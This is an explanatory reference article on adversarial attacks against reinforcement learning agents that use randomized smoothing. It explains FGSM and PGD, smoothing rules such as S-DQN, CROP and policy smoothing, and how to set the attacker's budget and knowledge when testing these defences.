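# Attacking reinforcement learning agents protected by randomized smoothing, and comparing how strong the attacks are

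## Background on agents, altered observations and randomized smoothing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn a numerical reward. Most modern agents process their observations with a neural network, and a tiny, carefully chosen change to a neural network's input can completely change its output. Randomized smoothing is one defence against such changes. It adds random noise to the agent's observations before the agent acts, in the hope that the noise will mask any small malicious change. The case for this defence rests partly on mathematical proof and partly on experiments that attack agents and measure how much reward they lose. These experiments are informative only if the attacks are strong, and the standard attacks do not account for the noise.

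### The vocabulary, through Pong

The Atari game Pong illustrates the basic terms. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a side scores when the ball gets past the other paddle. The *state* is everything in the game's memory at one moment, including the ball's position and speed. The agent receives only an *observation*, the picture on the screen, and responds with an *action*, such as moving its paddle up. The game then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward: +1 for winning a point, −1 for losing one, and 0 otherwise. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns an observation into an action. An *episode* is one complete game, which ends when one side has 21 points, so the total reward for an episode ranges from −21 to +21. "Reward" without qualification means this total.

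In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained the first deep network that learned to play such games from the pixels. They reduced each frame from 210 × 160 colour pixels to 84 × 84 grey ones and fed the network the last four frames together, because a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. The input is therefore 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, a figure that matters for the size of an attack. The same design worked for several games, but according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a network that had learned one game could not play another well, so a test on Pong tests only one particular network.

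### Scoring actions and outputting them directly

Mnih and colleagues called their design a deep Q-network, or DQN. For each available action $a$ it outputs a score $Q(s,a)$: an estimate of the future reward if the agent takes $a$ now and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. The agent takes the action with the highest score. Training relies on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

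$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$, a little below 1, discounts later rewards. Training repeatedly adjusts the network to shrink the gap between the two sides. Suppose the scores in some position are 1.30 for up, 1.28 for staying put and 0.90 for down. The agent moves up, but a change to the input that lowers the top score by 0.03 would make it stay put.

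A list of scores is little use when the action is continuous, such as the force on each joint of a walking robot. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that methods that learn the policy directly suit such tasks better. A common choice is proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). For continuous tasks, the paper's network outputs the mean of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and the agent draws its action from that distribution during training. PPO makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely. Its training objective gives no added benefit for pushing the ratio of new to old probability outside a narrow band (0.8 to 1.2 worked best in the paper's tests), which keeps a single update from ruining the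 policy. Unlike with a DQN, an attacker has no threshold to cross. A small change to the observation usually shifts the action a little, and a larger change shifts it more.

### How a false picture costs points

An attack on observations adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the observation $o$, so the agent applies its policy to $o + \delta$. The perturbation does not directly change the true state of the game, and the reward still depends on that state and the agent's action. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) set out the problem this way in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They also use Pong to show why timing matters, since an action is much more important when the ball is close to the paddle than when it is flying away.

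If the attack makes the agent stay put for one step as the ball approaches, the paddle ends up lower than it should be. Even if the next observation is unaltered, the agent is in a worse position and may not have time to reach the ball. An image classifier's mistake on one photograph does not affect the next, but perturbations in reinforcement learning "compound along trajectories" (*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The number of actions an attack changes is therefore a poor measure of its strength, since one changed action at the right moment can lose a point, while fifty may not affect the score when the ball is at the far end.

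### Norms and gradient attacks

A limit on the size of $\delta$ needs a definition of size. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number, and the $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line length:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

For $\delta = (0.03, -0.04)$, the $\ell_\infty$ norm is 0.04 and the $\ell_2$ norm is 0.05. The two can differ much more on an image. Changing all 28,224 numbers of the Pong input by 0.001 gives an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.001 and an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.001 × √28,224 = 0.168, so a budget means little unless its norm is stated.

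Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a very cheap way to spend an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\epsilon$, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Let $J(x)$ be a loss that grows as the network's output moves away from the right answer. Its gradient records how fast the loss rises with each input number. FGSM moves every number by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

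$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x))$$

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the success of the fast gradient sign method to networks being nearly linear, which lets many tiny changes add up. Changing each of 28,224 inputs by $\epsilon = 0.001$ can shift the output of a linear unit by about 28 times the average size of its weights, though no pixel visibly changes.

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, carried the method over to trained agents; *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) reports independent work from the same months. A DQN posed a technical obstacle. Picking the top score is an all-or-nothing operation, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues got round this by turning the scores into probabilities, for the purpose of computing the attack only:

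$$J(o) = -\log \frac{\exp Q(o,a^*)}{\sum_a \exp Q(o,a)}$$

where $a^*$ is the action the agent would take on the true observation. They attacked agents on four Atari games, using three training algorithms, and in many cases an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.001 removed half the reward or more. In their Pong example the agent chooses a good move from the true picture, but after the perturbation it misses the ball and loses the point. A change that small vanishes when one stores the image in ordinary 8-bit form, where brightness moves in steps of about 0.004, so this attacker must be able to alter the numbers after any such conversion. Each average also rests on only ten episodes. Still, the drops appeared in every game and under every training algorithm, which leaves little doubt that undefended agents are fragile.

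FGSM takes one leap and trusts the gradient at the starting point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient each time and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the budget:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^t))\right)$$

The projection $\Pi$ keeps each number within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Take the input (0.50, 0.20), with gradient (3, −4), $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.004$. The first step gives (0.504, 0.196), and the second gives (0.508, 0.192) if the signs of the gradient stay the same. A third such step would give (0.512, 0.188), which is outside the budget, so the projection changes it to (0.510, 0.190). Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs. The first step then moves the input 0.004 along (0.6, −0.8), to (0.5024, 0.1968), and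 the projection shortens $\delta$ if its length exceeds the budget.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from image classifiers and assumes that the attacker follows the gradient of the function actually in use. Against an agent, PGD is also used to change only the next action, without accounting for later ones. Later researchers therefore trained a second agent to choose perturbations that lower the victim's reward over the whole episode. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) lists SA-RL and PA-AD as attacks of this type in its literature review.

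### Randomized smoothing of a classifier

The defence took its standard form in image classification, with Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Start with any classifier $f$. The smoothed classifier $g$ adds Gaussian noise $z$ of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the input, passes the result to $f$, and repeats this many times. Its answer is the label that $f$ returns most often:

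$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\left(f(x+z) = c\right), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the winning label under the noise and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the answer of $g$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.90 becomes 1.282. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $p_A = 0.90$ and $p_B = 0.05$, the radius is 0.05 × (1.282 + 1.645) = 0.146.

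The proof is easiest to follow with only two labels. A perturbation shifts every noisy copy by $\delta$. The worst $f$ for the defender has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, so that the shift carries as many copies as possible across it. Even then, the winning label keeps a share of $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The argument doesn't depend on the inner workings of $f$, which is why the method scales to large networks. Knowing only $p_A$ and $p_B$ is not enough to prove a larger radius.

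A radius of 0.146 is small, though. The $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.001 that often halved the reward of undefended agents allows an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 0.168 on a Pong-sized input, which exceeds that radius. Adding more noise can increase the radius, but it lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with $\sigma = 0.25$ had 67% ordinary accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. With $\sigma = 1.00$, certified accuracy was 12% at radius 3.0, but ordinary accuracy fell to 44%.

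Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the vote uses a finite number of noisy copies and the certificate holds with a stated statistical confidence. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. At that confidence, 100 copies can certify a radius of at most about $1.5\sigma$, even if all of them agree, and certifying $4\sigma$ requires on the order of 100,000 copies. An agent would have to repeat this sampling at every step.

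*Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) applies the same radius formula to a DQN, with actions in place of labels. The resulting guarantee covers one action at one step. A guarantee on total reward needs a separate proof because an attacker can react to the effects of earlier noise. Kumar and colleagues provide such a proof.

### Why the noise matters to the attacker

To change the action of an undefended DQN, an attacker needs only one altered observation that changes which action scores highest. A smoothed DQN takes a vote over many noisy copies of the observation, so the attacker has to change the action chosen on enough copies to change the vote. For an observation of 28,224 numbers and $\sigma = 0.1$, a typical noise vector has an $\ell_2$ length of about 16.8, so the network almost never processes a point near the clean observation. Ordinary FGSM and PGD compute their gradients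 near the clean observation, and those gradients may have little to do with the gradients at the noisy copies.

The attack can still succeed, because the noise is spread equally over all directions and its standard deviation along any single line is only $\sigma$. A perturbation of length 0.168, a hundredth of the length of the noise, still shifts the cloud of noisy observations by 1.68 standard deviations in the perturbation's direction. In the worst case of the two-label formula, this shift lowers a winning share of 0.90 to about 0.35. To find the right direction, the attacker needs a gradient that accounts for the noise.

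Work on classifiers had already produced a remedy. For randomized defences, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends sampling the randomness repeatedly at every step and averaging the gradients. Cohen and colleagues attacked their own classifier this way, using 1,000 noisy copies of the input at each of 20 PGD steps. They cautioned that raising the average loss is not quite the same as changing the majority vote, and left the development of effective attacks on smoothing to others. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) then introduced an attack adapted to smoothed classifiers.

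Evaluators who leave the smoothing noise out of their attacks risk mistaking a weak attack for a strong defence. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that noise-based defences often owe most of their apparent robustness to gradients that mislead the attacker. Smoothing, however, guarantees that no attack within the certified radius can succeed, up to the stated confidence. Beyond that radius, the only evidence of robustness comes from attacks. Sun and colleagues attacked their own smoothed DQN with ordinary PGD and with a version that included the smoothing noise, both with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. In Pong, the rewards under the two attacks were within a point of each other, less than the spread between episodes. In Freeway, ordinary PGD lowered the average reward from 34.0 to 32.0, while the version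 with noise lowered it to 6.6.

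## Find out how the smoothed agent picks its action

Someone testing a smoothed agent should first write down the exact rule that turns noisy observations into an action, because an attack that includes the noise has to reproduce that rule. Researchers use the name "randomized smoothing" for at least four rules, which can choose different actions from the same picture. Some software also uses the name loosely. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) presents a testing library whose "randomized smoothing" adds a small amount of noise once, with $\sigma = 0.01$. The library's "median smoothing" takes a median over the last five observations and adds no random noise.

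The deployed agent may not be smoothed. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) studies groups of agents that must reach their goals without colliding. It reports certificates for smoothed policies but deploys the unsmoothed ones, because smoothing with $\sigma = 0.10$ lowered the success rate to about 65% when there was no attack. The certificates therefore don't cover the deployed agents, and an ordinary attack is the right test for them.

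### The four rules

In the formulas below, $o$ is the observation and $z$ is the Gaussian smoothing noise. An attacker adds $\delta$ to $o$ before the agent adds $z$.

Policy smoothing, the method of Kumar and colleagues, uses one draw of noise per step:

$$a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o + z)$$

The agent runs its network once per action, as an unsmoothed agent does, so the defence adds almost no computing time. However, it makes the action random. The same picture can make the agent move up one time and down another, so an attacker who cannot see the noise can only change the odds. Newer work still builds on this rule. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) uses it with a different training method, and *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) also assumes a policy smoothed with Gaussian noise.

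Kumar and colleagues' Atari agents look at four frames at a time, and each frame keeps the noise it received when it first appeared, so only 7,056 of the 28,224 noise values are new at each step. Sun and colleagues instead add fresh noise to the whole state for every copy. An attack that redraws all the noise at every step therefore fits Sun and colleagues' agents but models Kumar and colleagues' policy smoothing incorrectly.

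Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, average a DQN's scores over $m$ noisy copies and take the action with the highest average:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} Q(o + z_i,\, a')$$

Wu and colleagues clip each score to a range they estimate from a sample of states, then average the clipped scores. The clipping is part of the rule because it can change which action has the highest average. "A CROP agent" also doesn't fully describe the rule, because they switch to a one-draw policy for some of their bounds on total reward.

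S-DQN, from Sun and colleagues, takes a vote. Each noisy copy first passes through a denoiser $D$, a network trained to remove the noise, and then through the DQN. The copy casts one vote for its top-scoring action:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[a' = \arg\max_{b} Q(D(o + z_i),\, b)\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if $a'$ is the copy's top action and 0 otherwise. This rule is the closest to the smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues. Vote shares always lie between 0 and 1, so there is no need to estimate the range of the scores. Every copy counts equally, regardless of its margin.

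For continuous actions, Sun and colleagues' S-PPO uses a median. The policy network outputs a mean $\mu_j$ for each part $j$ of the action, such as the force on one joint, and the agent takes the median of these means over the noisy copies:

$$a_j = \mathrm{median}\left(\mu_j(o + z_1), \ldots, \mu_j(o + z_m)\right)$$

Outliers barely affect a median, which helps when $m$ is small. The agent computes the median separately for each joint, so the network may not have produced the resulting combination of forces for any single copy.

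### One picture, different actions

This example uses one Pong picture and five noisy copies of it. For each copy, the invented numbers below show a DQN's scores and the paddle speed a continuous-action agent would choose, where +1 is full speed upwards. For simplicity, the denoiser leaves every copy unchanged.

| Noisy copy | Up | Stay | Down | Top action | Paddle speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
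| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | up | +0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | up | +0.4 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | up | +0.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | stay | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | down | −0.9 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.52 | | +0.02 |

The voting agent moves up, because "up" gets three votes and two other actions get one each. The averaging agent stays put, because "stay" scores well on every copy while "up" scores very poorly on two of them. A policy-smoothing agent sees only one copy, and it moves down if that copy is the fifth. The median agent moves up at a tenth of full speed.

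The rules also differ in what it takes to change the action. The vote changes if two of the first three copies switch from "up" to "stay", and a shift of slightly more than 0.1 in the gap between those scores is enough on each copy. The averaging agent's choice depends on the total over all copies, so one copy can decide it alone. If the fifth copy's score for "down" were 4.0 instead of 1.2, the average for "down" would rise to 1.08 and beat "stay". With scores clipped at 1.5, the average would reach only 0.58 and the agent would still choose "stay". Neither change affects the vote. Similarly, lowering the fifth paddle speed from −0.9 to −5 leaves the median at +0.1, because an attacker can only change the median by moving the copies near the middle.

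### How S-DQN and S-PPO learn to cope with noise

S-DQN starts from a DQN that already plays well. Sun and colleagues freeze that network and train only the denoiser in front of it. During training, the agent acts on observations that have been noised and then denoised, and occasionally makes random moves to explore. It stores the clean observation $o$, the action $a$, the immediate reward $r$ and the next clean observation $o'$ from each step. The training algorithm then draws stored steps, adds new noise to $o$ and adjusts the denoiser to reduce a weighted sum of two losses.

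The reconstruction loss is the average squared difference between the denoised picture and the clean one, over all $N$ numbers in the picture:

$$L_R = \frac{1}{N}\left\|D(o + z) - o\right\|_2^2$$

The temporal-difference loss compares two estimates of what the action was worth:

$$\eta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o', a') - Q(D(o + z), a)$$

The first part of $\eta$ is the target from the Bellman equation, computed on the clean next observation. The last term is the frozen DQN's score for the action, computed on the denoised picture. The loss is $\eta^2/2$ when $|\eta|$ is smaller than 1 and $|\eta| - 1/2$ when it is larger, so that a few very bad estimates do not dominate training. For example, if $r = 0$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and the best next score is 1.30, the target is 1.287. If the denoised picture gives the action a score of 1.10, then $\eta = 0.187$ and the loss is about 0.017. Training pushes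 the denoiser towards pictures that bring the score closer to 1.287.

In Pong, for example, the ball covers only a few pixels, so a denoiser that erased it would have a small reconstruction error but ruin the agent's play. The second loss, the temporal-difference loss, probably helps because it depends on the scores, which should get worse if the ball disappears.

The denoiser was essential in Sun and colleagues' set-up. Without it, the agent's clean reward in Pong was −21.0, and it scored 0 in Freeway. But other ways of training can work. Kumar and colleagues trained DQNs directly on noisy frames for 10 million steps, compared with 300,000 frames for S-DQN's denoiser, and their agents played a one-round version of Pong well enough to get useful certificates.

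S-PPO trains its policy network directly on noisy observations instead of using a denoiser, because Sun and colleagues found that PPO agents tolerate Gaussian noise better than DQNs do. At each step, the network processes several noisy copies of the observation and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each. The agent takes the median of the means and the median of the standard deviations, and draws its action from the resulting Gaussian. Training uses the usual PPO update, except that the ratio of new to old action probabilities is computed from this smoothed policy. In testing, the agent uses the median of the means as its action instead of sampling, so the only randomness an attacker faces comes from the smoothing noise.

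### What the noise costs

Sun and colleagues also added noise to DQNs that had not learned to handle it. Three of these agents, RadialDQN, SADQN and WocaRDQN, had been trained against small perturbations. The normalized column is an average over Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner, and all figures are clean rewards.

| Agent | Normalized, no noise | Normalized, with noise | Pong, no noise | Pong, with noise |
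|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadialDQN | 0.926 | 0.310 | 21.0 | −21.0 |
| SADQN | 0.949 | 0.345 | 21.0 | −21.0 |
| WocaRDQN | 0.865 | 0.253 | 20.0 | −21.0 |
| Ordinary DQN | 1.000 | 0.424 | 21.0 | −20.8 |
| S-DQN on an ordinary DQN | – | 0.989 | – | 20.4 |

S-DQN kept nearly all of the reward that the ordinary DQN earned without noise. RadialDQN averaged 0.310, with a complete collapse in Pong. A calculation made for this reference from the published rewards gives the same average, with RadialDQN scoring 0 in Pong, 0.65 in Freeway and 0.28 in RoadRunner when noise is added. On the scale used in this calculation, 0 is the lowest possible score in Pong and zero points in the other games, and 1 is the ordinary DQN's reward without noise.

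On Freeway with noise, all four agents without a denoiser had the same average reward, 22.2, and the same spread, 2.2. The most likely explanation is that the noise made each of them repeat one action whatever the picture showed. Such an agent is immune to attacks on its observations, and RadialDQN with noise scored 22.2 under S-PGD, an attack that includes the noise, at every budget from 0.01 to 0.05. Testers who look only at how much reward an attack removes would call this agent perfectly robust, although the noise had already cut its reward by a third.

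These results don't show that adding noise at test time always ruins a DQN. Sun and colleagues used $\sigma = 0.1$ in Pong, but Wu and colleagues had found 0.01 to 0.03 suitable for almost all the agents they tested in that game. The Freeway result is harder to explain. Wu and colleagues reported that Freeway tolerates large noise and tested values up to 1.0, yet Sun and colleagues' agents lost about a third of their reward at 0.1. Differences in the agents or in the image processing may be responsible.

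The comparison is also weak evidence about policy smoothing as its inventors used it. Kumar and colleagues added noise during training as well as testing, and they used DQNs for three of their four tasks and DDPG, a method for continuous actions, for the fourth. Sun and colleagues describe earlier smoothed agents as smoothed only at test time, and they list policy smoothing as a method for PPO. The difference in training matters because, as Wang and colleagues explain, an agent loses reward if the noise in training doesn't match the noise in testing. A tester should take the description of a defence from its original paper or code, not from a later paper that compares its own method with it.

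Continuous-action agents lost much less. On the simulated robots Walker and Hopper, noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ lowered an ordinary PPO agent's normalized clean reward from 0.870 to 0.783, while S-PPO reached 0.929. One of the other agents improved slightly with noise, from 0.830 to 0.847. On Humanoid, S-PPO earned 6,956 against 4,913 for ordinary PPO without noise, but on the four-legged Ant it earned less, 5,654 against 6,141.

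### Choosing sigma

As with smoothed classifiers, more noise can add robustness but lowers performance when there is no attack. Sun and colleagues measured this trade-off for S-DQN with S-PGD. The budgets in the table are $\ell_\infty$ limits on the perturbation at each step. They are 0.05 in Pong and Freeway, and 0.02 in RoadRunner, where almost no agent withstood attacks at 0.05.

| $\sigma$ | Pong, clean | Pong, attacked | Freeway, clean | Freeway, attacked | RoadRunner, clean | RoadRunner, attacked |
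|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.0 | −20.8 | 34.0 | 0.0 | 45,180 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 21.0 | −20.6 | 33.6 | 0.0 | 47,480 | 3,460 |
| 0.10 | 20.4 | 18.4 | 34.0 | 6.6 | 39,200 | 11,160 |
| 0.15 | 18.8 | 14.4 | 26.4 | 20.2 | 16,860 | 11,160 |

In Pong, raising $\sigma$ from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers the clean reward by 0.6 points but turns a near-total defeat under attack into a comfortable win. A further increase to 0.15 makes the agent worse both with and without an attack. In Freeway, the same increase lowers the clean reward by 7.6 points but triples the reward under attack. The best value also depends on the attack budget. In RoadRunner, $\sigma = 0.05$ gives the highest reward under a budget of 0.01, but $\sigma = 0.10$ does better under a budget of 0.02. Each average covers only five episodes, so small differences in the table mean little, but the large ones show that a claim about S-DQN's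 robustness should include the value of $\sigma$.

Raising $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered S-PPO's clean reward from 4,798 to 4,207 on the Walker robot but raised it from 3,392 to 3,642 on Hopper.

Both Wu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues call $\sigma$ the "smoothing variance", but their formulas use it as the standard deviation. A tester who took 0.1 for the variance would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.316, more than three times the intended value, and so would be testing a different agent.

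### How many noisy copies the agent uses

When the sample count $m$ is small, an agent that averages, votes or takes a median still behaves partly at random. Suppose the agent would choose "up" on a single noisy copy with probability 0.6 and "stay" with probability 0.4. A vote over five copies chooses "up" only 68% of the time, while a vote over 100 copies does so about 97% of the time. A small perturbation can change the outcome of close decisions like this one.

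Sun and colleagues measured how $m$ affects speed and clean reward:

| Sample count $m$ | S-DQN in Pong, seconds per step | S-DQN in Pong, clean reward | S-PPO on Walker, seconds per step | S-PPO on Walker, clean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0042 | 18.2 ± 3.2 | 0.0019 | 4,654 ± 168 |
| 5 | 0.0092 | 20.4 ± 0.5 | 0.0022 | 4,593 ± 92 |
| 10 | 0.0106 | 20.6 ± 0.5 | 0.0026 | 4,442 ± 86 |
| 100 | 0.1154 | 21.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0094 | 4,552 ± 65 |

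With five copies, S-DQN regains most of the average reward that it loses with one. For S-PPO, the average reward shows no clear trend, but the spread shrinks as $m$ grows. The time matters to a tester because every test needs many episodes. S-DQN would need about 23 seconds with five copies, and nearly five minutes with 100, to run 2,500 steps, the episode length that Sun and colleagues assume for their Atari certificates. These estimates were calculated for this reference from the times in the table. Wu and colleagues used 10,000 copies to compute certified radii. If the time kept growing in proportion, S-DQN would need more than 11 seconds per step with that many.

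$m$ can change between results in the same paper. The clean rewards in Sun and colleagues' main comparison match the entries for $m = 5$ for S-DQN and $m = 100$ for S-PPO. Their certified radii for S-DQN use 100 copies, and their bounds on total reward use one. A tester should run the attack with the sample count that the deployed agent uses, and ask for that number when someone quotes a reward or a certificate.

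## Set the attacker's budget and knowledge

A test's result depends on the attacker's limits as well as on the agent. In Pong, Sun and colleagues attacked three unsmoothed agents trained to resist small perturbations. When the attacker could change each pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the agents averaged between 19.6 and 21.0 points. At 0.02, two of them lost nearly every point, and at 0.03 all three did. The smoothed agent S-DQN still averaged 20.2 at 0.03, so a tester who stopped at 0.01 would have found no clear difference between it and the others.

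### A limit at every step

Most tests limit the perturbation at each step $t$ separately, usually in the $\ell_\infty$ norm:

$$\|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } t$$

The attacker cannot carry unused budget over to a later step. In Pong, the attacker has the same budget when the ball is far away as when the ball is about to reach the paddle.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, turned this kind of attack into a formal model, the state-adversarial decision process. To the usual states $\mathcal{S}$, actions $\mathcal{A}$, reward function $R$, probabilities $p$ of moving from one state to another and discount $\gamma$, it adds $\mathcal{B}(s)$, the set of observations that the attacker may show the agent when the true state is $s$:

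$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{B}, R, p, \gamma), \qquad \mathcal{B}(s) = \{\hat{s} : \|\hat{s} - s\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

At each step the attacker looks at $s$ and picks some $\hat{s}$ from $\mathcal{B}(s)$ to show the agent. The optimal attacker against a given policy minimizes that policy's expected reward from every state.

A follow-up paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), notes that the defender may have no best stationary policy against an optimal attacker. A stationary policy treats the same observation the same way at every step. A test therefore measures how well one particular policy performs under attack, and there may be no ideal stationary policy to compare it with.

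The model is still in use. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) adopts it with a fixed $\ell_\infty$ limit at every step. It also corrects a constant in the 2020 paper's upper bound on how much reward an attack can remove. The bound is this constant multiplied by how far the attack can shift the agent's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the correction raises the constant from 19,802 to 20,000. But the total discounted reward can fall by at most 200, so the bound is informative only when the shift is below 0.01, and for most agents a tester still has to run attacks.

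### One limit for the whole episode

Kumar and colleagues instead give the attacker a single $\ell_2$ budget $B$ for all $H$ steps of the episode:

$$\|(\delta_1, \ldots, \delta_H)\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{H} \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \le B$$

The attacker can divide $B$ as it likes, and so can save it for the steps that matter most. With $B = 0.25$, it can make a perturbation of length 0.005 at each of 2,500 steps, one of length 0.025 at each of 100 steps, or a single one of length 0.25. (Readers who check the formula in the original paper should know that it uses $\epsilon_t$ for the perturbation and $\delta_t$ for the smoothing noise.)

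An $\ell_2$ limit of $\epsilon$ at each step implies a total of at most $B = \epsilon\sqrt{H}$ over $H$ steps, and Sun and colleagues use this bound to convert one limit into the other. A certificate for $B$ covers every attacker limited to $\epsilon$ per step, but a certificate for $\epsilon$ per step does not cover every attacker limited to $B$, because such an attacker can exceed $\epsilon$ at some steps. An attack that spreads its budget evenly is therefore a weak test of a certificate for $B$.

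The perturbation allowed at each step also depends on the length of the episode. A round of Pong in Kumar and colleagues' tests typically lasts about 100 steps, so $B = 0.25$ allows 0.025 per step if spread evenly. Sun and colleagues assume a full game lasts 2,500 steps, so the same $B$ allows only 0.005 per step.

### What the attacker knows

The safest assumption is that the attacker knows everything except the noise the agent is about to draw. It knows the weights of the network and any denoiser, the smoothing rule, $\sigma$, the sample count and the true state. S-PGD, for example, uses the Q-network, the denoiser and $\sigma$. Kumar and colleagues also let the attacker see all earlier states, observations, actions and noise draws. A real attacker may not see the noise directly, but the agent's actions can reveal something about it.

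The attacker must not know the noise that the agent will draw next. If it knew the noise $z$ that a one-draw agent was about to add, it could compute $o + z$ and attack the network there as though the agent had no defence. An evaluation script can leak this noise by accident if it gives the attack's and the agent's random number generators the same seed, because the attack's samples may then include the noise that the agent uses next. The attack would then look stronger than any real attacker could be.

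How much an attacker gains from remembering the past depends on the other rules. With a fixed limit per step and fresh noise on the whole observation, earlier noise affects the rest of the game only through the current state, so an attacker that sees the state gains nothing by remembering the noise. With an episode budget, it must also track how much of $B$ is left. If the agent stores noisy frames, the old noise still influences its next action, and a strong attack should account for it.

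The attacker doesn't need to randomize its perturbations. Kumar and colleagues prove that for any attacker that does, some deterministic attacker is at least as good at keeping the reward below a chosen threshold. Random starting points can still help an algorithm find that deterministic attacker.

### Why reacting to earlier steps breaks the classifier proof

The proof for smoothed classifiers requires the perturbation to shift the distribution of noisy inputs without changing its shape. The same proof covers a whole episode if the attacker fixes every perturbation before the episode begins, because the noise from all the steps can be joined into one long vector and the perturbations into another. An attacker that reacts during the episode changes the distribution's shape, so the proof no longer applies.

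Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-step episode. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the agent observes one number at each step and adds noise with $\sigma = 0.1$. The attacker leaves the first observation alone, then adds 0.1 to the second if the first noise draw was positive and subtracts 0.1 if it was negative. The noise at the two steps is independent without the attack. The attack creates a correlation of about 0.56 between the first draw and the total change to the second observation (noise plus attack), and raises the standard deviation of that total from 0.10 to 0.14. Shifting the original noise distribution by a fixed amount cannot produce this new distribution, so the classifier's radius formula does not apply.

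Even an attacker that looks only at the current state reacts to earlier noise in this sense, because the noise influenced the agent's earlier actions, and those actions influenced the state.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, in the worst case over all games and policies, such attackers can do no more damage than one that spends all of $B$ on a single number at the first step. Sun and colleagues' proof of their bound on total reward treats the perturbations for the whole episode as one fixed vector, so read strictly, it covers only an attacker that plans every change in advance. However, Kumar and colleagues' theorem depends on $B$ and $\sigma$ in the same way as that bound, so it should extend the published bounds to attackers that react.

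### Stored frames and valid pixels

Many agents look at several frames at once, so the rules must also specify whether the attacker can change a frame after the agent has stored it. In their tests, Kumar and colleagues let the attacker alter each frame only once, when it first appears, and the alteration stays for as long as the agent keeps the frame. They argue that this is realistic because an attacker who can tamper with what an agent sees can't necessarily tamper with its memory.

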